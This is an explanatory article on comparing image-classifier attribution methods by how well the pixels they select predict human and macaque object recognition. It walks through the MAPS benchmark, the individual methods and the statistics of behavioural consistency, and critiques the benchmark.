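# Ranking neural network attribution methods by how well they predict human and macaque vision

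## Attribution maps and the idea of testing them on primates

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns one number for each category on a fixed list, such as a list of ten that includes bear, elephant, apple, car and dog. These raw numbers, called logits, can take any value. A softmax function usually turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum of the results for all the categories. If the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for bear and 0 for each of the other eight categories, the probability is about 0.84 for dog and 0.11 for bear. The network's decision is the category with the highest number.

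The network's output doesn't show which part of the photograph led to it. An attribution method is meant to show this by giving each pixel a score for its importance to the network's decision. The scores for one image, one network and one method form an attribution map, which many papers call a "saliency map" and people usually view as a heatmap. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a method as a function of the network, the image and the output category, so the same photograph and network have different maps for "dog" and "bear".

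The many attribution methods give different maps for the same decision, so users have to choose among them. One proposal is to rank the methods by how well the pixels they pick out predict how humans and macaque monkeys recognise the same images.

### Different methods, different maps

Two common methods show why the maps diverge. The vanilla gradient method measures how much the probability of "dog" would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Occlusion covers a whole patch of the photograph and measures how far the probability falls. If the network's output for "dog" is already close to 1, a tiny change to one pixel of the dog's muzzle barely affects it, so the gradient there is near zero. A grey patch over the entire muzzle may still lower the probability sharply. In *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, a master's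 thesis from York University in Toronto, Al-Ghetaa (2024) describes this plateau in the output as a known weakness of simple gradient methods. Both calculations are still correct, but they measure different effects.

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such differences in *MAPS* (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies), the preprint that contains the fullest version of the primate benchmark, using 11 networks, 12 methods and 200 photographs. Because different methods produce numbers on very different scales, they first z-scored every map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then took the L2 distance between pairs of maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. After z-scoring, this distance depends only on how well the two patterns correlate. For two maps with *d* scores each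 and a correlation of *r*, it equals √(2*d*(1 − *r*)), so the distance is zero for identical patterns and √(2*d*) for uncorrelated ones.

For each photograph, Muzellec and colleagues compared maps from different methods applied to the same network, then maps from the same method applied to copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. The distances between methods were significantly larger than the distances between copies (p < 0.001). They conclude in their preprint that the choice of method can dominate what one infers about the network.

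There are two reasons for caution about the size of this gap. First, Muzellec and colleagues used publicly available pretrained weights, retrained only the final classification layer, and do not say how they produced the different initialisations. If the copies differed only in that layer, they shared nearly all of their weights, and their maps would probably be similar anyway. Second, in an earlier thesis on the same kind of maps, Al-Ghetaa found unexpectedly high distances even between maps that appeared to highlight the same areas. Al-Ghetaa attributes this partly to differences in numerical scale, which z-scoring removes, and partly to the small values that gradient methods scatter over every pixel, which remain after z-scoring.

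Evidence from outside vision also suggests that initialisation is not a minor matter. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a text dataset. They varied only the starting weights and fixed all other sources of randomness in training, including the order of the data. The networks they kept had nearly the same accuracy and output probabilities, yet in most cases the same attribution method gave very different attributions for two of these networks. The researchers also confirmed that different methods give different attributions for the same network. Because these were tiny networks trained from scratch on other kinds of data, the result does not contradict the MAPS measurement. It is well supported that the choice of method matters, but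 the MAPS measurement does not establish as a general rule that the choice of training run hardly matters.

Researchers call the conflict between methods the disagreement problem, a term from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which combined interviews with data scientists and a count of how often popular methods conflict. It found no principled, well-established way for practitioners to settle such conflicts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the measurements covered six methods and four benchmarks, and the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

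*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because they differ in quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the stronger claim that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both make the same underlying choices, such as which neutral baseline image to compare the photograph with. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and agreement would be surprising. The same paper cites a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including linearity (the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps), completeness (the scores add up to the change in output they are supposed to explain) and a criterion close to faithfulness.

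If this is right, which method is best depends on the purpose. It also helps explain why evaluation has been so difficult. Gevaert and colleagues point out that nobody has a set of perfect attribution scores to check against. They sort existing approaches into human evaluation, where people judge whether a map makes sense or helps them predict the network; axioms that a method should satisfy; and perturbation tests, which remove the supposedly important pixels and measure how far the network's output drops. The primate benchmark uses pixel removal, as perturbation tests do, but measures how often participants recognise the object in a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out. Participants never see or judge the maps themselves.

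### Three relations between map, network and primate

A benchmark like this involves a map, a network and a primate, and each pair has its own relation:

- Faithfulness holds between map and network. It is the degree to which a map reports what the network actually used for its decision.
- Behavioural validity holds between map and primate. It is the degree to which the pixels a map selects predict how humans or macaques perform on the same images.
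- Behavioural similarity holds between network and primate. It is the degree to which the two succeed and fail on the same images, with no map involved.

Faithfulness and behavioural validity are easy to confuse. For instance, Muzellec and colleagues write that behavioural perturbations can serve as "a readout of explanatory fidelity", which sounds like faithfulness, but their experiments on humans and macaques directly concern behavioural validity.

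A network might correctly classify a photograph of a dog in snow by relying on the snow, because dogs stood in snow more often than bears or chairs did in its training photographs. A faithful map would then have its highest scores on the snow. If an experimenter keeps those pixels and greys out the rest, a person sees a white field and has to guess, so the map is useless as a guide to human recognition even though it is faithful to the network. The network may still resemble people in its behaviour, since both choose "dog" on the full photograph. They could even agree across a whole set of photographs if the dogs that people recognise most easily also happen to be the ones in snow.

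A different method, applied to the same network, might produce a map that picks out the contours of the ears and muzzle. People would easily recognise the dog from these pixels, and over many photographs their accuracy on the masked versions might closely track their accuracy on the originals, which would be good behavioural validity. But the map would be unfaithful, because the network used the snow. This worry is realistic because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces pictures strikingly similar to the output of some attribution methods. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), a paper on language models, also distinguishes attributions that are faithful from those that are only plausible to humans. Its purpose in using attributions is to detect a model's deficiencies, and it notes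 that these are usually cases where the model does not behave like a person. A network that recognises dogs by the snow is one such case.

In a third version the network does use the ears and muzzle, the map is faithful, and the selected pixels predict human performance well. The network nevertheless confuses distant dogs with bears, in photographs that give people no difficulty, and misses few of the dogs that people find hard. Here behavioural similarity is the relation that fails. (Strictly, a single photograph cannot establish behavioural validity or similarity, because the benchmark estimates both as correlations over a set of images. The dog in snow stands for a pattern that would have to repeat.)

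### Why humans and macaques

When both systems are networks, one can compute a map for each and compare the two directly. This does not work with a primate, because gradient methods need the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. A computer obtains it by working backwards through the network's known weights, which nobody can do with a human or macaque brain. Al-Ghetaa reasons that the fairest comparison would derive the explanation in the same way in both systems, but that since this is not feasible, the comparison has to use something both systems produce, namely their answers. Occlusion needs only answers, and vision scientists have long used a similar procedure on people, the Bubbles method, but it takes a very large number of trials. MAPS calls the network whose maps are available the reference. The target is the system, either a network or an animal, of which only behaviour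 is observable.

Humans and macaques can do the same task, in which a photograph appears for 100 milliseconds, a grey screen follows for another 100, and the participant then picks the object from two alternatives. Human participants did it online without training. The two adult male macaques touched their choice on a tablet, after training on other images of the same object categories. Muzellec and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between the image-by-image accuracies of humans and monkeys on the 40 photographs that both species saw. This correlation is the main justification for treating the two species as samples of one kind of visual system.

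Unlike the human experiments, the macaque experiments included neural recordings. The researchers implanted electrode arrays in the animals' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway that supports object recognition, and recorded its responses to the photographs. They could therefore test whether a map that predicts behaviour also predicts neural activity. Two animals are a small sample, but this matters less for comparing images than for comparing individuals.

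### Where the benchmark comes from

The idea of judging attribution methods by their alignment with humans predates MAPS. Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), in *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, a poster for the May 2024 Vision Sciences Society meeting, credit it to a 2022 paper by Kar and colleagues. The researchers tested only networks, examining ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and using AlexNet, an older one, in place of the human. Their ranking of attribution methods based on behaviour on masked images correlated at 0.65 with their ranking based on comparing the maps directly.

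Human data came in the same year, when Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) tested people on masked images made with ten attribution methods. They reported the work in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. The master's thesis followed in August and describes the work at length. Both give the same best combination of network and method and the same correlation with human behaviour, 0.45, but the abstract gives 300 pooled participants and the thesis 100. Both also use "target" and "reference" the other way round from MAPS, so the target is the network whose maps are under test and the reference is the human.

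The MAPS preprint appeared on 14 October 2025, with a second version the next day. It extended the work to macaques and IT recordings, and added a comparison with Bubbles. As of May 2026, the website of its first author, Muzellec, listed it as "under revision at Communications Psychology", and no journal version appears to have been published since. The poster, the abstract, the thesis and the preprint all come from Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University, so none of them independently replicates the others. It is unclear whether any outside group has repeated the experiments.

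The procedure has six steps. The researchers choose a set of networks and attribution methods. They measure how accurately humans and macaques recognise each original photograph, and look for the network whose image-by-image accuracies best match the primates'. They compute that network's attribution maps, and from each map they make masked images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels. Using pairs of networks, for which both sets of maps are available, they check that they can recover the similarity of the maps from behaviour on masked images. They then collect answers to the masked images from the network, human participants or both, and correlate these image by image with the primates' accuracy on the originals. Finally, they rank the attribution methods from highest correlation to lowest.

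## Choosing the networks and the attribution methods

For their benchmark, Muzellec and colleagues used 11 networks that other groups had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They name ten. Seven are ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and feed each layer's output to the next: AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compute at each layer how much each patch should draw on other patches (attention). The tenth is another ResNet-50, which learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph (self-supervised training).

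The 12 methods come from Captum, an open-source library. Six use gradients: the vanilla gradient (called "saliency" in Captum), input times gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Three more repeat the vanilla gradient, input times gradient and deconvolution on noisy copies of the image. The last three, occlusion, feature ablation and feature permutation, alter the image and measure how the output changes.

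In the formulas below, *F*(*x*) is the network's score for the category under explanation, and *xᵢ* is the value of pixel *i*. (A colour pixel really has three values, for red, green and blue, and the methods score each of them.)

### Gradient methods

The vanilla gradient method scores pixel *i* by ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*, the slope of the output *F* with respect to that pixel. Input times gradient multiplies this slope by the pixel's value, giving *xᵢ* · ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*.

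The vanilla gradient and input times gradient can rank pixels differently even in a network with only two input pixels. If the network computes *F* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the gradients are 3 and 1, so the vanilla gradient ranks the first pixel higher. If the first pixel is dark (*x*₁ = 0.1) and the second is bright (*x*₂ = 0.9), input times gradient gives 0.3 and 0.9, so it ranks the second pixel higher. The vanilla gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, while input times gradient measures how much each pixel contributes to the current output of 1.2.

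Before giving an image to the network, Muzellec and colleagues, like most people who use ImageNet networks, subtract the average ImageNet colour from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation. A pixel of exactly average colour becomes zero, so input times gradient gives it a score of zero whatever its gradient. If a dog's coat is close to that average colour, most of the dog gets low scores.

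Input times gradient shares the vanilla gradient's weakness on a plateau. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 after that. At a brightness of 0.8 both methods give the pixel a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline image *x*′ to the actual image:

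(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example, with a black baseline, the slope is 2 for the first five eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

GradientSHAP estimates a similar quantity by random sampling. For each sample, it picks a random baseline from a set of candidates and a random point between that baseline and the photograph, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. It averages the results over many samples. With a single baseline and enough samples, the average approaches integrated gradients. The name refers to SHAP values, which divide a network's output among its inputs using a rule from game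 theory.

SmoothGrad deals with noise. The vanilla gradient can change sharply between two photographs that look identical, and the resulting maps are speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the photograph *N* times and averages the gradients:

(1/*N*) Σₙ ∂*F*(*x* + εₙ)/∂*xᵢ*

MAPS calls this Noise Tunnel Saliency, after the Captum function that adds the noise. Many implementations of the vanilla gradient report its absolute value, and Muzellec and colleagues do not say whether they took the absolute value before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +3 on half of the noisy copies and −3 on the other half, averaging the signed values gives 0, while averaging the absolute values gives 3.

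### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

These two methods also send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, but they change what happens at a ReLU. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In the ordinary gradient, a signal travels back through a ReLU only if the unit was active, meaning that its input was positive when the network processed the photograph. Deconvolution ignores this condition and lets the returning signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. With three units, the rules give the following:

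| Unit | Input when processing the photograph | Signal coming back | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If one pixel feeds all three units with a weight of 1, its score is the sum of each column: 2 for the ordinary gradient, 11 for deconvolution and 6 for guided backpropagation. Deconvolution credits the pixel with 5 points through unit 2, which was inactive and so passed nothing on to the output. Both modified methods drop unit 1, through which the pixel lowers the score. Al-Ghetaa describes the results of guided backpropagation as cleaner and more precise, at the price of leaving out whatever suppresses the prediction. (Guided backpropagation is also largely insensitive to the network's weights, which matters for what a high benchmark score shows about the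 network.)

ConvNeXt complicates this because it has no ReLUs. It uses a smooth alternative called GELU, as vision transformers usually do. If the software changes the backward rule only at ReLUs, deconvolution and guided backpropagation on ConvNeXt both reduce to the ordinary gradient. Muzellec and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. It could be important because, in the human experiments, they use deconvolution on ConvNeXt as their example of a poor method and SmoothGrad on ConvNeXt as their example of a good one. They may therefore have compared an unsmoothed gradient with a smoothed one.

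### Methods that alter the image

Occlusion scores a patch by the drop in output when it is covered, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with the patch covered). The patch moves across the image, and each pixel's score comes from the patches that covered it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used a patch 16 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 image, the size used in MAPS, this would take 27 × 27 = 729 runs of the network. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured about 11 seconds per image for occlusion, compared with 0.03 seconds for the vanilla gradient.

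Feature ablation generalises occlusion by removing any chosen group of features. Al-Ghetaa describes it as setting parts of the input to zero or another baseline value, whereas Muzellec and colleagues describe it as disabling channels inside the network, which does not directly produce a score for each pixel. Feature permutation replaces a feature's value with the value from another photograph in the same batch. The replacement is realistic because it comes from a real image, but the map then depends on which other photographs were in the batch.

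MAPS omits two popular related methods, RISE and LIME. RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked versions of the photograph and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for that version. The Bubbles method uses a similar procedure with human participants. LIME divides the image into small regions, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible.

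### Class activation maps and transformers

The MAPS set also omits Grad-CAM, which is more surprising because it is one of the most widely used attribution methods. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids. Each grid *A*ᵏ shows where in the image one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the score with respect to a grid's cells to get that grid's weight αₖ. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids, sets negative values to zero, giving ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ), and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with weights that involve second and third derivatives. Other variants, such as Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, estimate each grid's importance from the class score instead of from gradients.

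Gradient methods and occlusion work on vision transformers without modification. Grad-CAM needs a small change, which is to arrange the values computed for each patch back into a grid. There are also methods designed for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information flows from each patch to the output:

*R*ₗ = ½(*A*ₗ + *I*)*R*ₗ₋₁

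*A*ₗ contains the attention weights at layer *l*, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. The identity matrix *I* represents the information that each patch carries over unchanged, and the calculation starts from *R*₀ = *I*. The map comes from the final matrix's row for the class token, an extra element that the network uses to classify the image. Since the formula does not include the score *F*, the map is the same for "dog" and "bear".

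AttnLRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards layer by layer, with special rules for attention, so it does depend on the category. Both methods are hard to use in a benchmark that compares many networks. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer-type networks, and only the original design, ViT-B/16, had the structure that these methods require. Swin, which is also in the MAPS set, lacks that structure.

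### Settings that can change the ranking

Anyone who runs these methods has to settle several details first, and each of them can alter which pixels come out on top.

One is the choice of score, which can be either the logit for "dog" or the probability after the softmax. The gradient of the probability *p* depends on all the logits *z*:

∂*p*(dog)/∂*xᵢ* = *p*(dog) × (∂*z*(dog)/∂*xᵢ* − Σₖ *p*ₖ ∂*z*ₖ/∂*xᵢ*)

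In the photograph with logits of 5 for dog, 3 for bear and 0 for the rest, the probability of dog is about 0.84. Suppose a pixel in the fur raises both the dog and bear logits with a slope of 2, while a pixel on the ear raises only the dog logit, with a slope of 1. The fur pixel then ranks first for the dog logit, but the ear pixel ranks first for the dog probability, with a slope of about 0.13 against 0.08, because fur does little to distinguish dogs from bears. Participants choose between two named objects, so the probability ranking seems closer to what they need, but neither score matches their task exactly. The difference between the two objects' logits would, although it would require a separate map for each alternative.

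The choice of which category to explain also matters when the network is wrong. Nishankar and colleagues always explain the predicted category. Muzellec and colleagues don't specify which they explain. For a network with an accuracy of 0.91, this choice affects about one photograph in eleven.

The effects of baseline and sign are visible in the two-pixel network from before, where *F* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9:

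| Method | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 | Ranked first by signed score | Ranked first by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3 | 1 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0.3 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline (0) | 0.3 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 2 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline (1) | −2.7 | −0.1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 |
| Occlusion of one pixel with mid-grey (0.5) | −1.2 | 0.4 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 |

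Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values before they rank pixels, so a pixel that strongly lowers the score for "dog" is as likely to remain visible as one that strongly raises it. One can defend this because both kinds of pixel influence the decision, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether a method correctly separates evidence for a category from evidence against it. Rao and colleagues instead counted only positive scores.

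Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of smoothing attribution maps. They assembled grids of four photographs from different categories and measured what share of the positive scores for one category fell in the correct quarter. On VGG19, integrated gradients performed poorly until they blurred the map, after which it did better than Grad-CAM. But their widest blur spanned 257 pixels in an image 448 pixels across. A blur that wide does little harm when the map only has to show which quarter of the image matters, but it would erase the detail a person needs to recognise a dog from 5% of its pixels. Blurring also helped input times gradient on VGG19, but not on ResNet-18 or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the recentring in effect randomises the signs of the contributions, so averaging neighbours no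 longer separates positive from negative.

Finally, the methods differ in resolution. In many networks, the layer that Grad-CAM uses is a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. If each method selects 5% of the pixels, Grad-CAM selects about two and a half cells, while a vanilla gradient map may select some 2,500 separate pixels scattered over the image. People might recognise the object more easily in one of the resulting images for reasons that have little to do with which map is better.

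Resolution is tied to depth, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than tracing a decision back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and input times gradient to the same last layer, both located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM did. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer at which people apply it.

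### Whether a method's quality carries over between architectures

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether some attribution methods are better than others regardless of the network, using 13 methods, eight networks and 1,000 photographs. One network was ResNet-50, a conventional convolutional network. The other seven were transformers or hybrids, including Swin and two versions of EfficientViT, whose linear attention takes less computation than standard attention.

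Their main comparison used the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a rectangle drawn around the object. They ranked the methods separately for each network and correlated the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was only 0.17.

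Some methods did well on one network and badly on another. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of photographs with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with the larger EfficientViT. Picking a pixel at random does better, at about 60%, because the objects are large and central. Grad-CAM++ fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad varied less, from 70% to 97%, and had the best average rank across the eight networks.

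The Pointing Game is a lenient test, and eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 92% on it. So for the gradient and class activation methods, the researchers also computed the share of a map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline. No method exceeded 60% on this measure on any network, and Grad-CAM lost most of its lead. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. It is similar to SmoothGrad, but uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of the mean.

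Neither measure establishes faithfulness, because a faithful map would score badly if the network used the background. The benchmark also included two faithfulness measures, but the methods did not differ significantly on either. On one, every method scored near zero (p = 0.57). On the other, Grad-CAM's score changed sign between networks, from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT, and the differences between methods just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

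The networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in size may explain part of the apparent effect of architecture. Because only one was a conventional convolutional network, the results provide little evidence about whether rankings carry over between such networks, for example from VGG19 to ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues also did not test ConvNeXt or measure primate behaviour. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that a method that performs well on one network will do so on another.

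### Picking one network

The 11 networks and 12 methods form 132 possible pairs, and testing people on masked images from all of them would be very expensive. MAPS therefore picks the network first, using only clean images. Muzellec and colleagues computed each network's consistency with the target, which is the image-by-image correlation between the two systems' accuracies, and chose the network with the highest value as the reference. When the target was itself a network, they averaged the correlation over 20 random selections of 80 photographs. The best match for ResNet-50, for example, was VGG19, with a correlation of 0.74.

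Retraining the final layer gave all the networks the same ten categories. It took only five passes through 1,400 photographs and left each network close to its published form, so the maps trace the features the network learned from ImageNet.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design ideas from transformers, ranked first for humans. Its accuracy was 0.91 and its consistency with human participants 0.53, over 1,280 photographs. That count is puzzling because Muzellec and colleagues describe a collection of 1,600 photographs, with 1,400 for training and 200 for testing. They set aside 40 of the 200 for the experiments on masked images, leaving 160. If the 1,280 came from the same collection, at least 1,120 of them must have been training photographs. Networks tend to be more accurate on photographs they were trained on than on new ones, and their pattern of errors may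 also differ. Muzellec and colleagues don't say whether they avoided this problem, for instance by training and testing on different parts of the collection in turn.

Muzellec and colleagues name the self-supervised ResNet-50 as the best match for the macaques in the main text, but ConvNeXt in the caption of the figure with the behavioural results. If the main text is right, the procedure matched humans and macaques to different networks, even though the two species' accuracies correlate at 0.79. This could reflect a real difference between the species, or several networks could have been nearly tied. Muzellec and colleagues report no test of whether either species' best match was reliably ahead of the runner-up.

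Selecting for consistency also comes close to selecting for accuracy. Across the 11 networks, accuracy correlated with consistency at 0.90 for humans and 0.80 for macaques. Muzellec and colleagues take this as a sign that more accurate networks share a visual strategy with primates. A less interesting explanation is that any system that gets most photographs right will fail mainly on those difficult for everybody, such as photographs with tiny or hidden objects.

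Apart from cost, there are two good reasons to fix the network first. If a network relies on the snow, even a faithful method gets a low score, and choosing a network that behaves like people makes this less likely. Fixing the network also limits the number of comparisons. The best of 132 pairs on 40 photographs would probably score well partly by luck, whereas ConvNeXt was chosen without using the masked images or those 40 photographs.

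Similar behaviour on whole photographs does not guarantee that two systems use the same pixels, which weakens the argument. A network with somewhat lower consistency might rely on parts of the image that are more useful to people, but MAPS would not detect this because it discards that network before making any masked images for human participants.

The more serious problem is that each score depends on both the network and the method. The low correlation between rankings in the August 2026 benchmark, the effect of batch normalisation on smoothing and the absence of ReLUs in ConvNeXt all suggest that the order of the methods could change with the network. MAPS partly addresses this by choosing its best and worst methods from an average over many pairs of networks before applying them to ConvNeXt. But the best method on average may not be the best for ConvNeXt. Repeating the human experiment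 with the second most consistent network would be a relatively cheap way to find out how much the ranking depends on the choice of network.

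## Measuring recognition image by image in humans and macaques

In the MAPS task, the viewer sees a photograph for 100 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 100 milliseconds, and then chooses between two standard pictures, one of the object in the photograph and one of a different object, the distractor. The ten object categories are bear, elephant, face, apple, car, dog, chair, plane, bird and zebra, so each photograph can appear with nine different distractors.

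The short display gives participants only a single glance. An eye movement in response to an image takes about 200 milliseconds to begin, according to *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018), a study of humans and macaques on a very similar task. Participants also don't know what the distractor is until the photograph has disappeared, so they can't prepare by looking for one telling feature, such as a zebra's stripes.

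Muzellec and colleagues recruited their human participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They report that 58 people each gave at least 108 responses per clean image, but also that nobody saw an image more than once. The 108 is probably the total across all participants, or 12 for each distractor. For 40 images, that makes 4,320 trials, close to the roughly 4,000 they report elsewhere. But 58 people could give only 58 responses to an image if each saw it once, so some of them must have seen it again.

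The two macaques worked in their home cages, started each trial themselves and had up to 1.5 seconds to choose. Their set contained 1,320 photographs, 40 of which were reserved for the experiments on masked images. The remaining 1,280 probably explain the number of photographs in the comparison of ConvNeXt with humans. That comparison seems to have used the larger macaque set, with human answers from earlier work, although the set may still have overlapped with the training photographs.

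### From answers to a pattern over images

The measure of performance is image-level accuracy, or B.I1. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of correct choices for image *i* when the distractor is object *j*, then

B.I1(*i*) = (1/9) Σⱼ *p*(*i*, *j*)

Suppose people see a photograph of a dog 12 times with each distractor. They are right every time against seven of the nine distractors, 9 times out of 12 against the elephant, and 6 times out of 12 against the bear. B.I1 is then (7 + 0.75 + 0.5)/9, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5.

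For a network, the share of correct choices becomes the probability of choosing the correct object over the distractor. Rajalingham and colleagues calculate it by rescaling the network's probabilities for the two objects to add up to 1. With logits of 5 for dog, 3 for bear and 0 for the rest, the network's probability of choosing dog is 0.88 against bear and 0.99 against any other object. Its B.I1 for this photograph is 0.98.

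Consistency, the correlation between two systems' lists of these values, reveals much more than average accuracy does, because two systems can both be right 90% of the time and fail on entirely different photographs. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) argues for comparing decisions stimulus by stimulus for this reason, and counts how often two systems are both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two unrelated systems with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. A related measure, error consistency, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two systems agreed on 90% of images, their error consistency would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

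B.I1 is finer than a record of right and wrong, because it averages many answers to the same image. In the MAPS version, though, it doesn't correct for response bias. Someone who picks "dog" whenever they are unsure will be more accurate on dogs and less accurate on bears, even if they see both equally well. Rajalingham and colleagues avoid this by using *d*′, which compares how often participants correctly choose an object with how often they choose it wrongly:

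*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate)

*Z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With plain percentages, people's bias towards answering "dog" on both clean and masked images would raise the consistency between the two, regardless of which pixels the mask kept.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Every estimate of B.I1 has some sampling error. If people's true accuracy on a photograph is 0.9, the standard error is about 0.03 with 108 answers and 0.05 with 36, the number Muzellec and colleagues collected for each masked image. This error lowers the correlation between two sets of B.I1 estimates even if the underlying accuracies are identical.

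To estimate how much noise there is, Muzellec and colleagues randomly split the trials for each image into two halves, compute B.I1 from each half and correlate the results. They repeat this 100 times and take the average, *r*. Because each half contains only half the trials, *r* is lower than the reliability of the full data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

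The formula holds because averaging the two halves of the data halves the noise variance. If *S* is the variance of the true accuracies across images and *N* is the noise variance in one half, the correlation between the halves is *r* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). The reliability of the full data is then *S*/(*S* + *N*/2), which equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, a half-split correlation of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.80.

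The noise ceiling is the highest correlation one can expect between two systems, given the reliability of both sets of data:

noise ceiling = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A network that always gives the same output for the same image has a reliability of 1. If the human data have a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling is √0.80, or 0.894. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.53 by this ceiling gives 0.59. The correction is larger when both systems are noisy. If humans and macaques each had a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling would be 0.80, and the same raw correlation would become 0.66.

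The 0.53 here is ConvNeXt's consistency with humans. It is unclear whether Muzellec and colleagues corrected it for noise, but they state that the reliability of every dataset exceeded 0.8, so the corrected value is at most 0.59. Squaring a corrected correlation gives the share of repeatable variation in one system that the other predicts, so ConvNeXt predicts at most about 35% of the repeatable differences between images in human accuracy.

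### Similar on objects, different on single images

Rajalingham and colleagues' comparison is still the most extensive of this kind. They used 24 objects and made 100 images of each by placing a computer-generated object, at a random position, size and angle, on an unrelated background. This prevented a network from using an object's usual surroundings to recognise it, such as snow to recognise a dog. The 1,472 human participants completed 927,296 trials, and five macaques completed 836,117 in about three months. For single images, the researchers focused on 240 of the 2,400, with an average of 1,424 human trials each. The task differed slightly from the one in MAPS because the two choices followed the image without a blank screen in between.

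The researchers compared the pooled human answers with those of the macaques, five other people and six networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the noise-corrected correlations. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was the network most consistent with humans.

| What the correlation compares | Macaques | Five other humans | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on each object, against all others | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
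| Performance on each image, against all other objects | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
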